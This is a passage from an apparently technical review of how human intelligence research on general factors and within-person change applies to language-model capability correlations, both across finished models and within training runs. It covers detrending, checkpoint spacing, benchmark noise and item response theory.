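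In the paper's simulations, the standard error of the index fell from about 0.2 with 25 people and 25 occasions to 0.06 with 250 of each, and nearly all the improvement came from the extra people. If this carries over to studies of checkpoints, a researcher who wants to know what is common to both levels should prefer more training runs to more checkpoints per run.

### One person, ninety occasions

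An earlier study of one person seems to contradict these results. For *The validity of the Cattel-Horn-Carroll model on the intraindividual approach*, Gomes, de Araújo and colleagues (2014) gave a 23-year-old biology graduate the same nine tests 90 times over about three months. In the population, the tests form three factors (reasoning, vocabulary and speed) with a general factor above them. In this person, they found only the general factor, which explained 67% of the variance. The tests' loadings on it ranged from 0.61 to 0.97.

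But the participant was learning the tests. Scores rose throughout the series and reached the maximum on three tests. The analysis allowed for the influence of earlier sessions on later ones, but it did not first remove the upward trend. When Gomes and colleagues extracted three factors anyway, the tests grouped largely by the shape of their learning curves. One factor included tests where scores rose quickly and then levelled off, and another included tests where scores plateaued and then jumped. The strong general factor may mean only that all the scores improved with practice. The participant was also a co-author, although he knew nothing about models of intelligence when he took the tests.

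In the larger study, too, the general factor was stronger before the researchers removed the trends. The scores from a single training run, analysed without this correction, are much like this student's, except that they usually rise much further.

### Fluctuation and development

The review *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* distinguishes lasting change within a person from temporary variability. In a simple model of individual $i$'s score on test $j$ at time $t$, they are separate terms:

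$$x_{ijt} = \alpha_{ij} + \beta_{ij}t + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the starting level, $\beta_{ij}$ the rate of lasting change and $e_{ijt}$ the fluctuation around the trend. Ordinary intelligence research mostly correlates levels across people. Schmiedek et al. removed the trends and then correlated the fluctuations $e$ within each person. Researchers can also correlate the rates $\beta$ across people, to see whether those who change fastest in one ability also change fastest in others.

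*Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood* (Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger, 2019) combined 89 estimates from studies of this last kind. The estimates came from 22 datasets with more than 30,000 adults, typically followed for about eight years. On average, a common factor accounted for 60% of the variation in people's rates of change and 56% of the variation in their levels of ability. The common factor's share of the variation in rates of change rose from about 45% at age 35 to 70% at 85, though little of the data came from people under 50. When dementia was excluded or controlled for, the overall figure for change was 65%.

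The factor for change also resembled the factor for levels, though less closely than one published figure suggests. That figure is a congruence coefficient of 0.98, which compares the two sets of loadings but is high whenever the loadings are all positive and similar in size. Across tests, the correlation between shared variance in level and shared variance in change was 0.49. People's initial ability barely predicted how fast they would decline.

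Changes in two abilities can be coupled even when their average trends differ. Processing speed fell by about 0.07 standard deviations a year and verbal knowledge by only 0.02. But people who lost speed unusually fast also tended to do worse than others in verbal knowledge, and 46% of the variation in verbal knowledge's rate of change was shared. Two abilities can also decline at the same average rate without the same people losing the most of both. Tucker-Drob and colleagues add that a single statistical factor of change doesn't imply a single cause, because abilities that influence each other, as in mutualism, could also produce such a factor.

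The structure of abilities can also change as the abilities themselves change. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life*, a study of people born in 1936, found that abilities became more closely related between ages 70 and 82. Reasoning-type abilities became more central to $g$, and knowledge became less so. Infants seem to show the opposite trend. *The Structure of Developmental Variation in Early Childhood*, which used parents' reports of milestones, found that changes in different abilities were tightly linked early in life and less so by 12 months. A single correlation for a whole training run could average over shifts like these.

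### Which kind of evidence a training run resembles

A model's capabilities mostly grow during training, so studies of child development are a closer comparison than studies of ageing or daily testing. *Correlated longitudinal changes across linguistic, achievement, and psychomotor domains in early childhood* (Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob, 2011) provides the closest human figure. The study followed 8,950 children between the ages of about 3.7 and 7.2. Rates of growth in language, mathematics, reading, and gross and fine motor skills were all positively correlated, and a common factor accounted for 42% of the differences between children.

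A correlation from one training run is not comparable to that 42% or to the 60% for adults. Both figures describe how individuals differ in their rates of change, and one run gives only a single rate for each test. A comparable study of models would need many runs, to test whether those that improve unusually fast in coding also improve unusually fast in mathematics. The result would still depend on whether improvement is measured per token or per unit of computation. Children all age at the same rate, but a large model and a small one can train on the same number of tokens while using very different amounts of computation. If the large model learns everything faster per token, rates per token will show a strong common factor, but rates per unit of computation may not.

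The adult evidence is also misleading because adults' relative standing has largely settled. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 205 longitudinal studies, found that scores five years apart correlated at 0.76 for people aged 20. Stability was low in preschool children, as in the mutualism simulations, and it may also be low in models at early checkpoints.

Once an analyst removes the trend from a training run, the daily-testing evidence becomes the better comparison. It suggests that much of an apparent general factor will disappear with the trend, and that skills may turn out to compete. But people's scores and checkpoints' scores fluctuate for different reasons. Schmiedek et al. suspect that mood, effort and preferences matter, so that on a stressful day someone might keep up the tasks they enjoy and neglect the others, though the researchers had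 no data on mood or motivation for each task. A checkpoint's scores fluctuate because of its recent training and any noise in how the test samples and marks its answers. A person can also recover from a bad day overnight, whereas each stretch of training starts from the weights the last one left.

The filter that Schmiedek et al. used kept changes lasting a few days and removed slower ones. A model's public checkpoints, however, can be hundreds of billions of tokens apart. Brief fluctuations then fall between checkpoints, and what remains after de-trending may be slower changes in what the model is learning.

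## Capability correlations across different models

When researchers give many finished language models the same tests, nearly all the scores correlate positively, usually more strongly than people's scores on intelligence tests do. Researchers' estimates of how many factors account for these correlations vary more, from one to eight.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Pairs of tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Using a rule that weighs fit against simplicity, the researchers identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text). The three-factor model fitted poorly, as expected with hardly more models than tasks, though a second method produced much the same factors.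 The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored much above 1.

A larger sample gave a stronger general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and used 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Following a theory of human intelligence, they had expected four separate abilities under a general one, but that structure gave no usable solution. A general factor and one narrower factor for reading and knowledge fitted instead. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. However, the tests were rather similar. Nine of the twelve came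 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), wanted to predict the performance of future models. They took 77 models from 21 families, all without instruction tuning (later training to follow requests), and eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Within a family it rose regularly with the computation used in training:

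$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Here $S_m$ is model $m$'s score on the component, $C_m$ is its training computation, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for family $f$. In each of the twelve families Ruan and colleagues plotted, this line explained at least 94% of the variation, although a family can have as few as three models. Ten times more computation raised the component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by 0.17 in Pythia. Families may really differ this much in efficiency, but the Pythia models also used far less computation, and small models gain little on tests they can barely do.

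This across-model result comes closest to describing a training run, since computation also accumulates from one checkpoint to the next. But the points on each line are finished models of different sizes, so the equation doesn't show that a half-trained large model has the same scores as a finished small one.

More recent studies have used more tasks or more models. *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and specialist knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, kept five factors in its analysis of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles and language problems.

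| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, correlated factors | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor model with a general factor | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | 3 | Nearly 80% by the first, 97% by all three |
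| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | 8 | Number chosen using an 85% threshold |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 5 | First factor has 72% of what the five explain |

Papers also continue to report single-factor results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, one factor explained 81.5% across 83 models.

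### Why the numbers of factors disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it accounts for, in units of one test's variance. Maimon and colleagues used the 85% threshold and Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. Kearns used parallel analysis, which keeps only components with larger eigenvalues than random data would give. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis give very different counts in a small sample. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tasks, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.4 and many others would exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule would count many factors where there are none.

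The eight skills are probably more than noise, because they barely changed when Maimon and colleagues left out any one task, and they reappeared when the team left out 30% of the models at random. But close relatives of the omitted models usually remain in the sample, so a factor that reflects one model family could still reappear.

Analysts also choose how to divide shared variance among factors, because factors can be rotated without changing how well they fit the data. Maimon and colleagues required their eight skills to be uncorrelated, which spreads anything common to all tasks over several skills. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A general factor above the three could account for those correlations. "Eight skills" and "one dominant factor" may therefore partly be different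 descriptions of similar data.

The factors a study finds also depend on which tests and models it includes. A study without ethics questions can't find a factor for ethical judgment. The eight-skill study used only instruction-tuned models, and the open ones had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, so differences in size and tuning are less likely to dominate its results than those of a study whose models range from 0.4 to 530 billion.

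The percentages in the table are not directly comparable either. Principal components include variance specific to a single test, while factor analysis is designed to exclude it. Kearns's 72% is a share of only the variance that the five factors explain. The first eigenvalue in the same data was 11.7 out of 19, or 62% of all the variance. Using fewer tests also produces higher percentages. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance with four tests and 51% with 44.

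The number of factors therefore depends largely on how the data are analyzed. The evidence for the high positive correlations is much stronger, because they appear in all of these samples.

### Other reasons for the correlations

Model size is the most obvious alternative to a shared capability as an explanation for the correlations between task scores, and Kearns argues that the general factor is only a proxy for size. The thesis tested this by fitting a curve for each task that predicts the score from the number of parameters, then correlating the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size contributes, but most of the correlation remains.

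The thesis also offers a factor model that includes size, in which the dominant factor splits into two of similar strength, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance. This split is not strong support for the argument, because converting the scores to a logistic scale is enough to produce it. Another of the thesis's models makes only that conversion and leaves size out, and its split is almost the same, at 41% and 37%.

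Ilić and Gignac's results also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Their general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Two tests with the average loading of 0.81 would correlate at 0.66 through this factor, and size would account for 0.19 of that if it affected the tests only through the factor. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect the amount of training.

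It is also debatable whether size should be subtracted at all. If larger models are better at many tasks because they have more of a general capability, removing the effect of size removes some of that capability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead treat size as a predictor of the general factor. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found that the general factor rose reliably with size, while the part of the instruction-following score that was independent of the general factor did not. The correlations among finished models can be the same whether the general factor is a capability that grows with size or only a proxy for size.

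Scores rise with release date across models, much as they rise during a training run. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text. In Krakauer's analysis, one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that newer models built for step-by-step reasoning are more specialized. But the 92% figure rests on eight models and the 64% figure on four, too few to show a change in structure.

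Instruction tuning can raise some scores and lower others. Burnell and colleagues found that tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense because tuning shifts a model from predicting ordinary text towards answering requests. These two abilities will therefore look more separate in a sample that mixes tuned and untuned models than in a sample of only one kind. Hardy and colleagues found a similar contrast between following instructions and solving puzzles based on short stories, though the negative effect on the puzzles was not very reliable.

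When a developer's training text contains leaked test questions from several benchmarks, its scores on them rise together, which strengthens the correlations between those benchmarks. A leak from only one benchmark raises that score alone and weakens its correlations with the others. Kearns discusses leaks as a reason to distrust single benchmarks, and hopes that combining many will average out the errors. That works if leaks affect benchmarks independently, but not if one developer's training text contains questions from many of them. Krakauer adds that laboratories deliberately optimize for well-known benchmarks, which could have the same effect without any leak.

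Finally, many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies, mergers or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are not independent cases. Suppose a leaderboard lists five unrelated base models and 99 near-identical descendants of each. Any correlation across these 500 models effectively rests on five data points. Two unrelated skills would show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 39% of the time with five independent models, but practically never with 500.

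Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so simple duplicates probably didn't create their general factor. But they reduced the set to 1,599 and then 591 largely by comparing models' names and sizes, and models with different names can share an ancestor. Hardy and colleagues estimated that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture. A model family can even have its own component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis by Burnham in which the second component was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

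### From a population to one model

A factor study's results apply to models like those in its sample and tests like those it used. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, so a model one standard deviation above the mean on one test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on another, with a typical error of 0.68 standard deviations. Maimon and colleagues ran 12 models on a task left out of the factor analysis and used the eight skills to predict how the other 48 would do. For tasks similar to those already in the battery, the predictions correlated with the real scores at more than 0.85.

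It is less clear which population these statements describe. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense, because developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests and because the available models change so quickly. A correlation from a 2024 leaderboard is best read as describing the open models people had submitted by then. Applying it to a 2026 model requires assuming that the pattern has persisted.

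The prediction can be wrong for a single model. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had one of the highest language-modelling scores in the study by Burnell and colleagues but was only average in comprehension and reasoning. Models with identical benchmark scores can also have different capability profiles. In the two-level model that Hardy and colleagues use, one model can reach a given mathematics score through general capability and another through a specific strength in mathematics.

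The correlations also don't show how any model acquired its abilities. As in the invented example of three models whose two tasks competed during training, we can't tell from the scores of finished models alone whether two abilities rose together. We also can't use those scores alone to predict what would happen if a developer trained one model on more code, because a correlation across models need not describe a process inside any of them, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about people.

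## Capability correlations within one training run

Nearly all scores rise during training, so an analyst has to remove this common rise before correlations within one run are informative. The method used to remove it can determine the result.

### Removing the trend

Suppose two unrelated skills each gain 10 points per checkpoint over ten checkpoints, and each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The steady rise gives each score a variance of 825 and the noise adds 25, so the expected correlation between the scores is about 825/850, or 0.97. First differences, the changes in score from one checkpoint to the next, remove this shared trend. Each change is 10 points plus the difference in noise between the two checkpoints. The 10 points are constant and the noise is independent between the skills, so the expected correlation between their changes is zero.

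The correlation is zero only on average over many such runs. Ten checkpoints give nine pairs of changes, whose correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.4 around zero. With 154 checkpoints, as in the Pythia models, the standard deviation would still be about 0.1.

Real learning curves also bend. Suppose the two unrelated skills start at 0 and close half of the remaining distance to 100 by each new checkpoint, so their scores without noise would be 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and so on. Both skills gain a lot early and little later, so their gains correlate too. The table gives approximate expected correlations, with the same noise as before.

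| Learning curve of both skills | Raw scores | Straight line removed | First differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, ten checkpoints | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Levelling off, ten checkpoints | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Levelling off, first three checkpoints left out | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Taking first differences fully corrects for the trend only when scores rise at a steady rate. Leaving out the steep early climb helps a great deal, but it discards the period in which the model learned most of what the tests measure. An analyst could instead fit a smooth curve to each score and correlate the deviations from those curves. However, a more flexible curve absorbs more of the real change. If coding stalls for a fifth of the run while vocabulary keeps improving, flexible curves will follow both scores, and the contrast will disappear from the deviations. The analyst therefore has to choose how slow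 a change must be to count as trend, preferably before seeing the correlations.

Scores that wander without any overall rise cause a similar problem. Suppose a large number of unrelated skills each go up or down at random from one checkpoint to the next, starting from wherever the last step left them. The principal components of such a random walk are cosine waves over time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved this in 2018, according to Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. The first component is half a wave, high at one end of the run and low at the other. The variance of the $k$-th component is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the first component's share is

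$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

A first component that explains 61% of the variance over a training run would therefore be expected even without a common factor. Ilić and Gignac's general factor explained a similar share, but they compared different models, not successive states of one model, so this kind of drift can't account for their result. Using first differences, the changes between successive checkpoints, solves the problem because the steps of a random walk are independent.

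Differencing doesn't help with a disturbance that affects every score at the same checkpoint. For example, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, left out Pythia-1B's checkpoint at step 116,000 because its weights were abnormally far from those of the neighboring checkpoints. They suspect the file wasn't saved properly. Suppose that two unrelated scores normally change by about one point between checkpoints, and that one damaged file out of 154 lowers both by ten points before they recover. The correlation between their changes would be about 0.57, entirely because of the damaged file. Rank correlations, which ignore the size of the drop, are much less sensitive to such accidents.

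### How the correction changes a measured correlation

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report one association both with and without corrections for the trend. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to match nested brackets. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 feed-forward blocks, which process it at each position. For each component, the researchers measured how much the model's error rose when they randomly disturbed that component's weights. They also measured how accurately a linear formula could estimate the distance back to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal activity.

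| Treatment of the trend | Median correlation over the 144 components |
|---|---|
| None | 0.713 |
| Linear trend over the order of checkpoints removed | 0.589 |
| Changes between neighbouring checkpoints | 0.053 |

These are measures of the model's internal parts, not test scores, but the statistical problem is the same. The third row gives almost no sign that the two measures change at the same checkpoints, although a reader who saw only the first two rows would conclude that they develop together in some detail. They could still be related, since both may follow the same slow process while noise dominates the changes from one checkpoint to the next.

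In the same model, the curvature of a component, meaning how steeply the error rises under very small changes to its weights, was correlated with how much the model's predictions changed when researchers disabled the component. This association also remained after differencing. The median correlation was 0.59 for the raw trajectories and 0.51 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's overall error, the size of its weights and the training step.

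However, Ji and colleagues also compared each component's curvature with the median effect of disabling a component, taken across the whole model. The correlation was 0.50, almost as high as with the component's own effect. With the effect of disabling another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. Most of the association therefore came from changes that affected the whole model at once. By contrast, a third measure, of how sensitive the predictions are to scaling a component's output, correlated at 0.97 with the component's own effect and at only 0.12 with the model-wide median.

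The same check would be useful for capabilities. Suppose changes in a coding score correlate at 0.5 with changes in a mathematics score. If the coding changes correlate just as strongly with the average change in all other scores, the 0.5 is not evidence of a special link between coding and mathematics. It may reflect a general factor, or just some checkpoints that are temporarily worse at everything.

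### How the spacing of checkpoints changes the result

A within-run correlation depends on where in the run the sampled checkpoints fall, because it averages over them. Suppose two skills climb together from 0 to about 80 early in training and then trade off, with one at 85 and the other at 75 at each later checkpoint, alternating which is higher. Ten checkpoints from before the climb and ten from after it give a correlation of 0.98. In the same run, one checkpoint from before and 99 from after give 0.44, and a sample taken entirely from after the climb gives −1.

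Evenly spaced checkpoints give most weight to late training, when scores change slowly. Logarithmic spacing, where each interval is a fixed multiple of the one before, gives much more weight to the early rise in scores. Pythia's schedule starts with logarithmic spacing and then switches to even spacing. First differences (the changes in score between consecutive checkpoints) on such a schedule cover very different amounts of training, from a single step in the first interval to a thousand in the last.

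Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of spacing in small transformers (the type of network that language models use). Each model had 2.65 million parameters and learned to predict numbers from examples of a linear relation. The training examples came from a fixed set of relations, and the size of this set varied between models, up to an unlimited supply. The researchers recorded the predictions of 24 models at 2,203 checkpoints each and analysed the predictions together.

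The first component mostly followed each model's error on a relation that all the models had seen in training, so it largely measured how far learning had progressed. The second separated a general method that works for any relation from one that relies on having memorized the relations in the training set. Models trained on an intermediate number of relations first approached the general method and then turned towards memorization. Together the two components explained only 27.5% of the variance.

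The researchers repeated the analysis on the logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone and on the evenly spaced ones alone, and got "fairly different results". The logarithmic results closely matched those from the combined set. The evenly spaced results differed enough that the researchers suggested other kinds of variation dominate when every stretch of training counts equally. Both results are valid because they describe different averages over the same run, but a study that reports only one can't show that its components describe the run as a whole.

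They also warn against reading too much into a turning point on a plot of two components, because the cosine waves of a random walk also produce them. They trusted theirs because the models' error on new relations, measured independently, was lowest at about the same checkpoints where the second component turned.

### Benchmark noise between checkpoints

First differences discard the large, reliable part of a score's history and keep the small changes, where noise matters most. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how large this noise is. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting weights, and tested each model at 21 checkpoints.

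The table shows some of their results. The third column is the standard deviation across the ten runs at each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints. The last column is the rank correlation between score and checkpoint order, which is 1 if the score never falls.

| Benchmark | Average final score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Steadiness of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
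| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, answering in words | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

If the differences between runs on ARC-Challenge are noise that is independent at each checkpoint, the change between neighbouring checkpoints has noise of $0.80 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.1 points. The average gain per interval was at most about 0.7 points, since random guessing scores 25% and there were 20 intervals. On HellaSwag, the noise would be only 0.3 points and the average gain up to 2.3 points. These noise figures may be too high, because some runs may be consistently better than others, and a consistent difference cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from the next.

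Noise on the scale of ARC-Challenge could hide even a perfect relation. Suppose the true gains on two such tests always rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The observed changes would correlate at only

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1.13^2} \approx 0.16$$

In principle, an analyst who knows the amount of noise can correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the share of the variance that is real, which here is also 0.16. But this magnifies the sampling error. An uncertainty of 0.1 in the observed correlation becomes about 0.6 in the corrected one, which is too large to distinguish a strong relation from a weak one.

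Longer intervals are a more practical remedy. A real gain accumulates over five checkpoints, while the noise in the difference between the first and last stays the same. Adding new questions also helps. Repeating the same questions doesn't help if the scoring is deterministic, because the checkpoint will give the same answers.

Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous scores, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, over accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation across runs from 46 to 382. But that ratio includes the score a model would get by guessing, which doesn't reflect learning. If guessing gives 0.25 on both measures, subtracting it leaves ratios of about 17 for accuracy and 26 for probability. On HellaSwag, the same subtraction leaves a lower ratio for probability (about 230) than for accuracy (about 390). Using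 probabilities did make scores rise more steadily during training on most benchmarks. The measure of steadiness increased from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, for example, but fell from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K.

Answer format, as well as noise, can distort correlations within a run. Two versions of MMLU use the same questions, but one has worded answers and the other has letters. Across 70 models, their scores correlated at 0.92. Yet over 210 billion tokens of training, scores on the worded version rose steadily while scores on the letter version stayed at chance. In a separate run of a 13-billion-parameter model, the letter score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook the worded score. A model apparently has to learn to answer with letters before the letter version can measure what it knows, so measurement invariance fails over training. Researchers who used the letter version to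 study a single run might conclude that knowledge arrives suddenly and is unrelated to everything that improved earlier.

### Question difficulties from finished models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory to reduce the noise in training curves. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 pretrained models on a public leaderboard, then applied those values, unchanged, to six training runs not used in the estimates: two Pythia models, two generations of OLMo, Amber and K2. They tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each run on six benchmarks.

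The method gives each checkpoint its own selection of questions. It estimates the checkpoint's ability from the answers so far, and the next question is the one that would add most to the precision of that estimate. A question with discrimination $a$ contributes information

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the chance of a right answer. For a question with $a = 2$, this is 1.0 when the checkpoint's ability equals the question's difficulty. It is only 0.07 when the ability is two units lower and the checkpoint would almost certainly fail. Early checkpoints therefore get easy questions, and later ones get harder questions.

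The table gives average results with 100 questions per benchmark. Rank distance, a test of validity, is how far a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. Total variation adds up a curve's upward and downward movements and divides the sum by the curve's net change, so a curve that only rises scores about 1. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between score and checkpoint order.

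| Method | Rank distance | Total variation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers, random questions | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Estimated ability, selected questions | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in validity comes from using the estimated difficulties, while most of the drop in noise comes from selecting the questions. With 500 random questions, the ability estimates were slightly noisier than plain accuracy. This partly explains why Madaan and colleagues found that item response theory did little to reduce noise, since the methods they examined used a fixed set of questions. Selection also avoids faulty questions. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while a selected set contained 0.01.

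Even so, with 500 selected questions the curves had a total variation of 4.9, meaning they moved nearly five times as far as their net change. First differences would be more reliable for these scores than for accuracy, but still noisy.

The results are indirect evidence that question difficulty is similar within runs and across models. If the questions that are hard for finished models were no harder than others for checkpoints, choosing questions by difficulty should not have made the curves smoother or better at predicting another benchmark. But the difficulties could shift substantially without undoing this improvement. For example, if all the hard questions were one unit harder for checkpoints than for finished models, the method would underestimate ability late in training, but the curve would still rise smoothly. The rank test doesn't isolate within-run change either, because it combines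 checkpoints from six different runs.

Researchers could test invariance directly by estimating the difficulties again from the checkpoints of one run alone and comparing each question's estimate with its leaderboard difficulty. Invariance would fail for questions that are much easier or harder within the run than their leaderboard difficulty implies. These might include questions whose answers appeared in the run's training text.

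Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability separately for each benchmark, so their main results don't show how benchmarks correlate within a run. They had tried estimating a single ability for all six benchmarks, and had tried statistical models with several abilities, but both gave worse results. This is a slight reason to doubt that one number could describe a checkpoint well, though they were judging evaluation methods rather than testing how many factors underlie the scores.

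### Pooling checkpoints from many runs

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, worked with far more runs. They took 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Each run supplied between 6 and 30 checkpoints. They estimated the question parameters from five of the 25 data mixtures, used them to measure the ability of checkpoints from the other 20 with only 50 questions per benchmark, and found that ability rose about linearly with the logarithm of training computation:

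$$\theta_i \approx a \log C_i + b$$

Ability estimated from easy questions also predicted results on hard ones. For example, ability on ARC-Easy predicted the curve on ARC-Challenge without any answers to the harder questions.

The analysis treats every checkpoint as a separate test-taker. Two test-takers may therefore be different stages of one run, models of different sizes, or models trained on different data. The question parameters reflect all these differences together, much as the covariance of pooled data combines between-group and within-group covariance.

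Differences between models can account for most of the variation in such a pool even when almost all of its test-takers are unfinished models. Suppose the computation used to train DataDecide's 14 final models grows by the same ratio from each size to the next, by a factor of 10,000 overall, and each run has 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Only one checkpoint in 20 is then a finished model, but 93% of the variance in the logarithm of computation lies between runs. If ability is linear in that logarithm, so does 93% of the variance in ability. The question parameters would then fit the pool well even if the questions behaved rather differently within a run.

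One could easily separate the two by estimating the question parameters twice, once from the final checkpoints alone and once from the checkpoints of individual runs, with a separate average for each run. Truong and colleagues instead divided their data by training mixture. Their results show that question parameters carry over to models trained on different data, which is useful for choosing training data, but don't show whether parameters estimated from finished models also hold over the course of a single run.

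Some evidence suggests that question parameters depend on the models used to estimate them. In the DataDecide models, which have at most a billion parameters, the HellaSwag questions had nearly the same estimated difficulty and discrimination, and the method found no useful trend on that benchmark. In the leaderboard models that Hofmann and colleagues used, HellaSwag questions ranged from very easy to very hard, and the benchmark tracked the training of 7-billion-parameter models well. These results aren't directly comparable, because one study analysed the probability of the right answer and the other analysed whether the answer was right. Still, researchers should check question parameters before applying them to a different group of models.

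### The common path of the Pythia models

Kishino and colleagues analysed training trajectories for five sizes of Pythia model, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without using benchmarks. They represented each checkpoint as a list of the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 short texts, and removed 300 texts whose values jumped erratically. The distance between two checkpoints' lists estimates how much their predictions differ, in bits per byte of text.

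In a principal component analysis of all five Pythia sizes together, the top components had similar values for every size, so the trajectories overlapped. The sizes separated in the lower components, which looked more like noise. At the broadest level, Pythia models of different sizes therefore pass through similar states in training.

This is the most direct sign so far that large changes within runs have the same structure in different models, but the top components may mostly reflect how far training has progressed, as the first one did in the small transformers. The Pythia models also learn from the same text in the same order, so a shared path might come from the data. Finally, a component of log-probabilities isn't a capability, since two checkpoints can differ in the probabilities they give to thousands of texts and still answer the same test questions correctly.

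The same data also show how checkpoints fluctuate late in training. From step 120,000 to 130,000, the squared distance between a model's weights and their starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The squared distance between its predictions and their starting point grew much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.2, so ten times as many steps increased it only about 1.6 times. The exponent was 0.33 in the largest model and 0.15 in the smallest.

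Late in training, the models' predictions thus stayed within a fairly narrow region while the weights kept drifting. This part of the run is the most similar to testing an adult day after day, when scores fluctuate around a stable level, so it may be the best place to look for within-run correlations that don't come from a trend. However, with an exponent of 0.2, the squared distance after 1,000 steps, the interval between Pythia's checkpoints, is already about 63% of the squared distance after 10,000 steps. Much of the fluctuation therefore happens between public checkpoints, where researchers can't track it.

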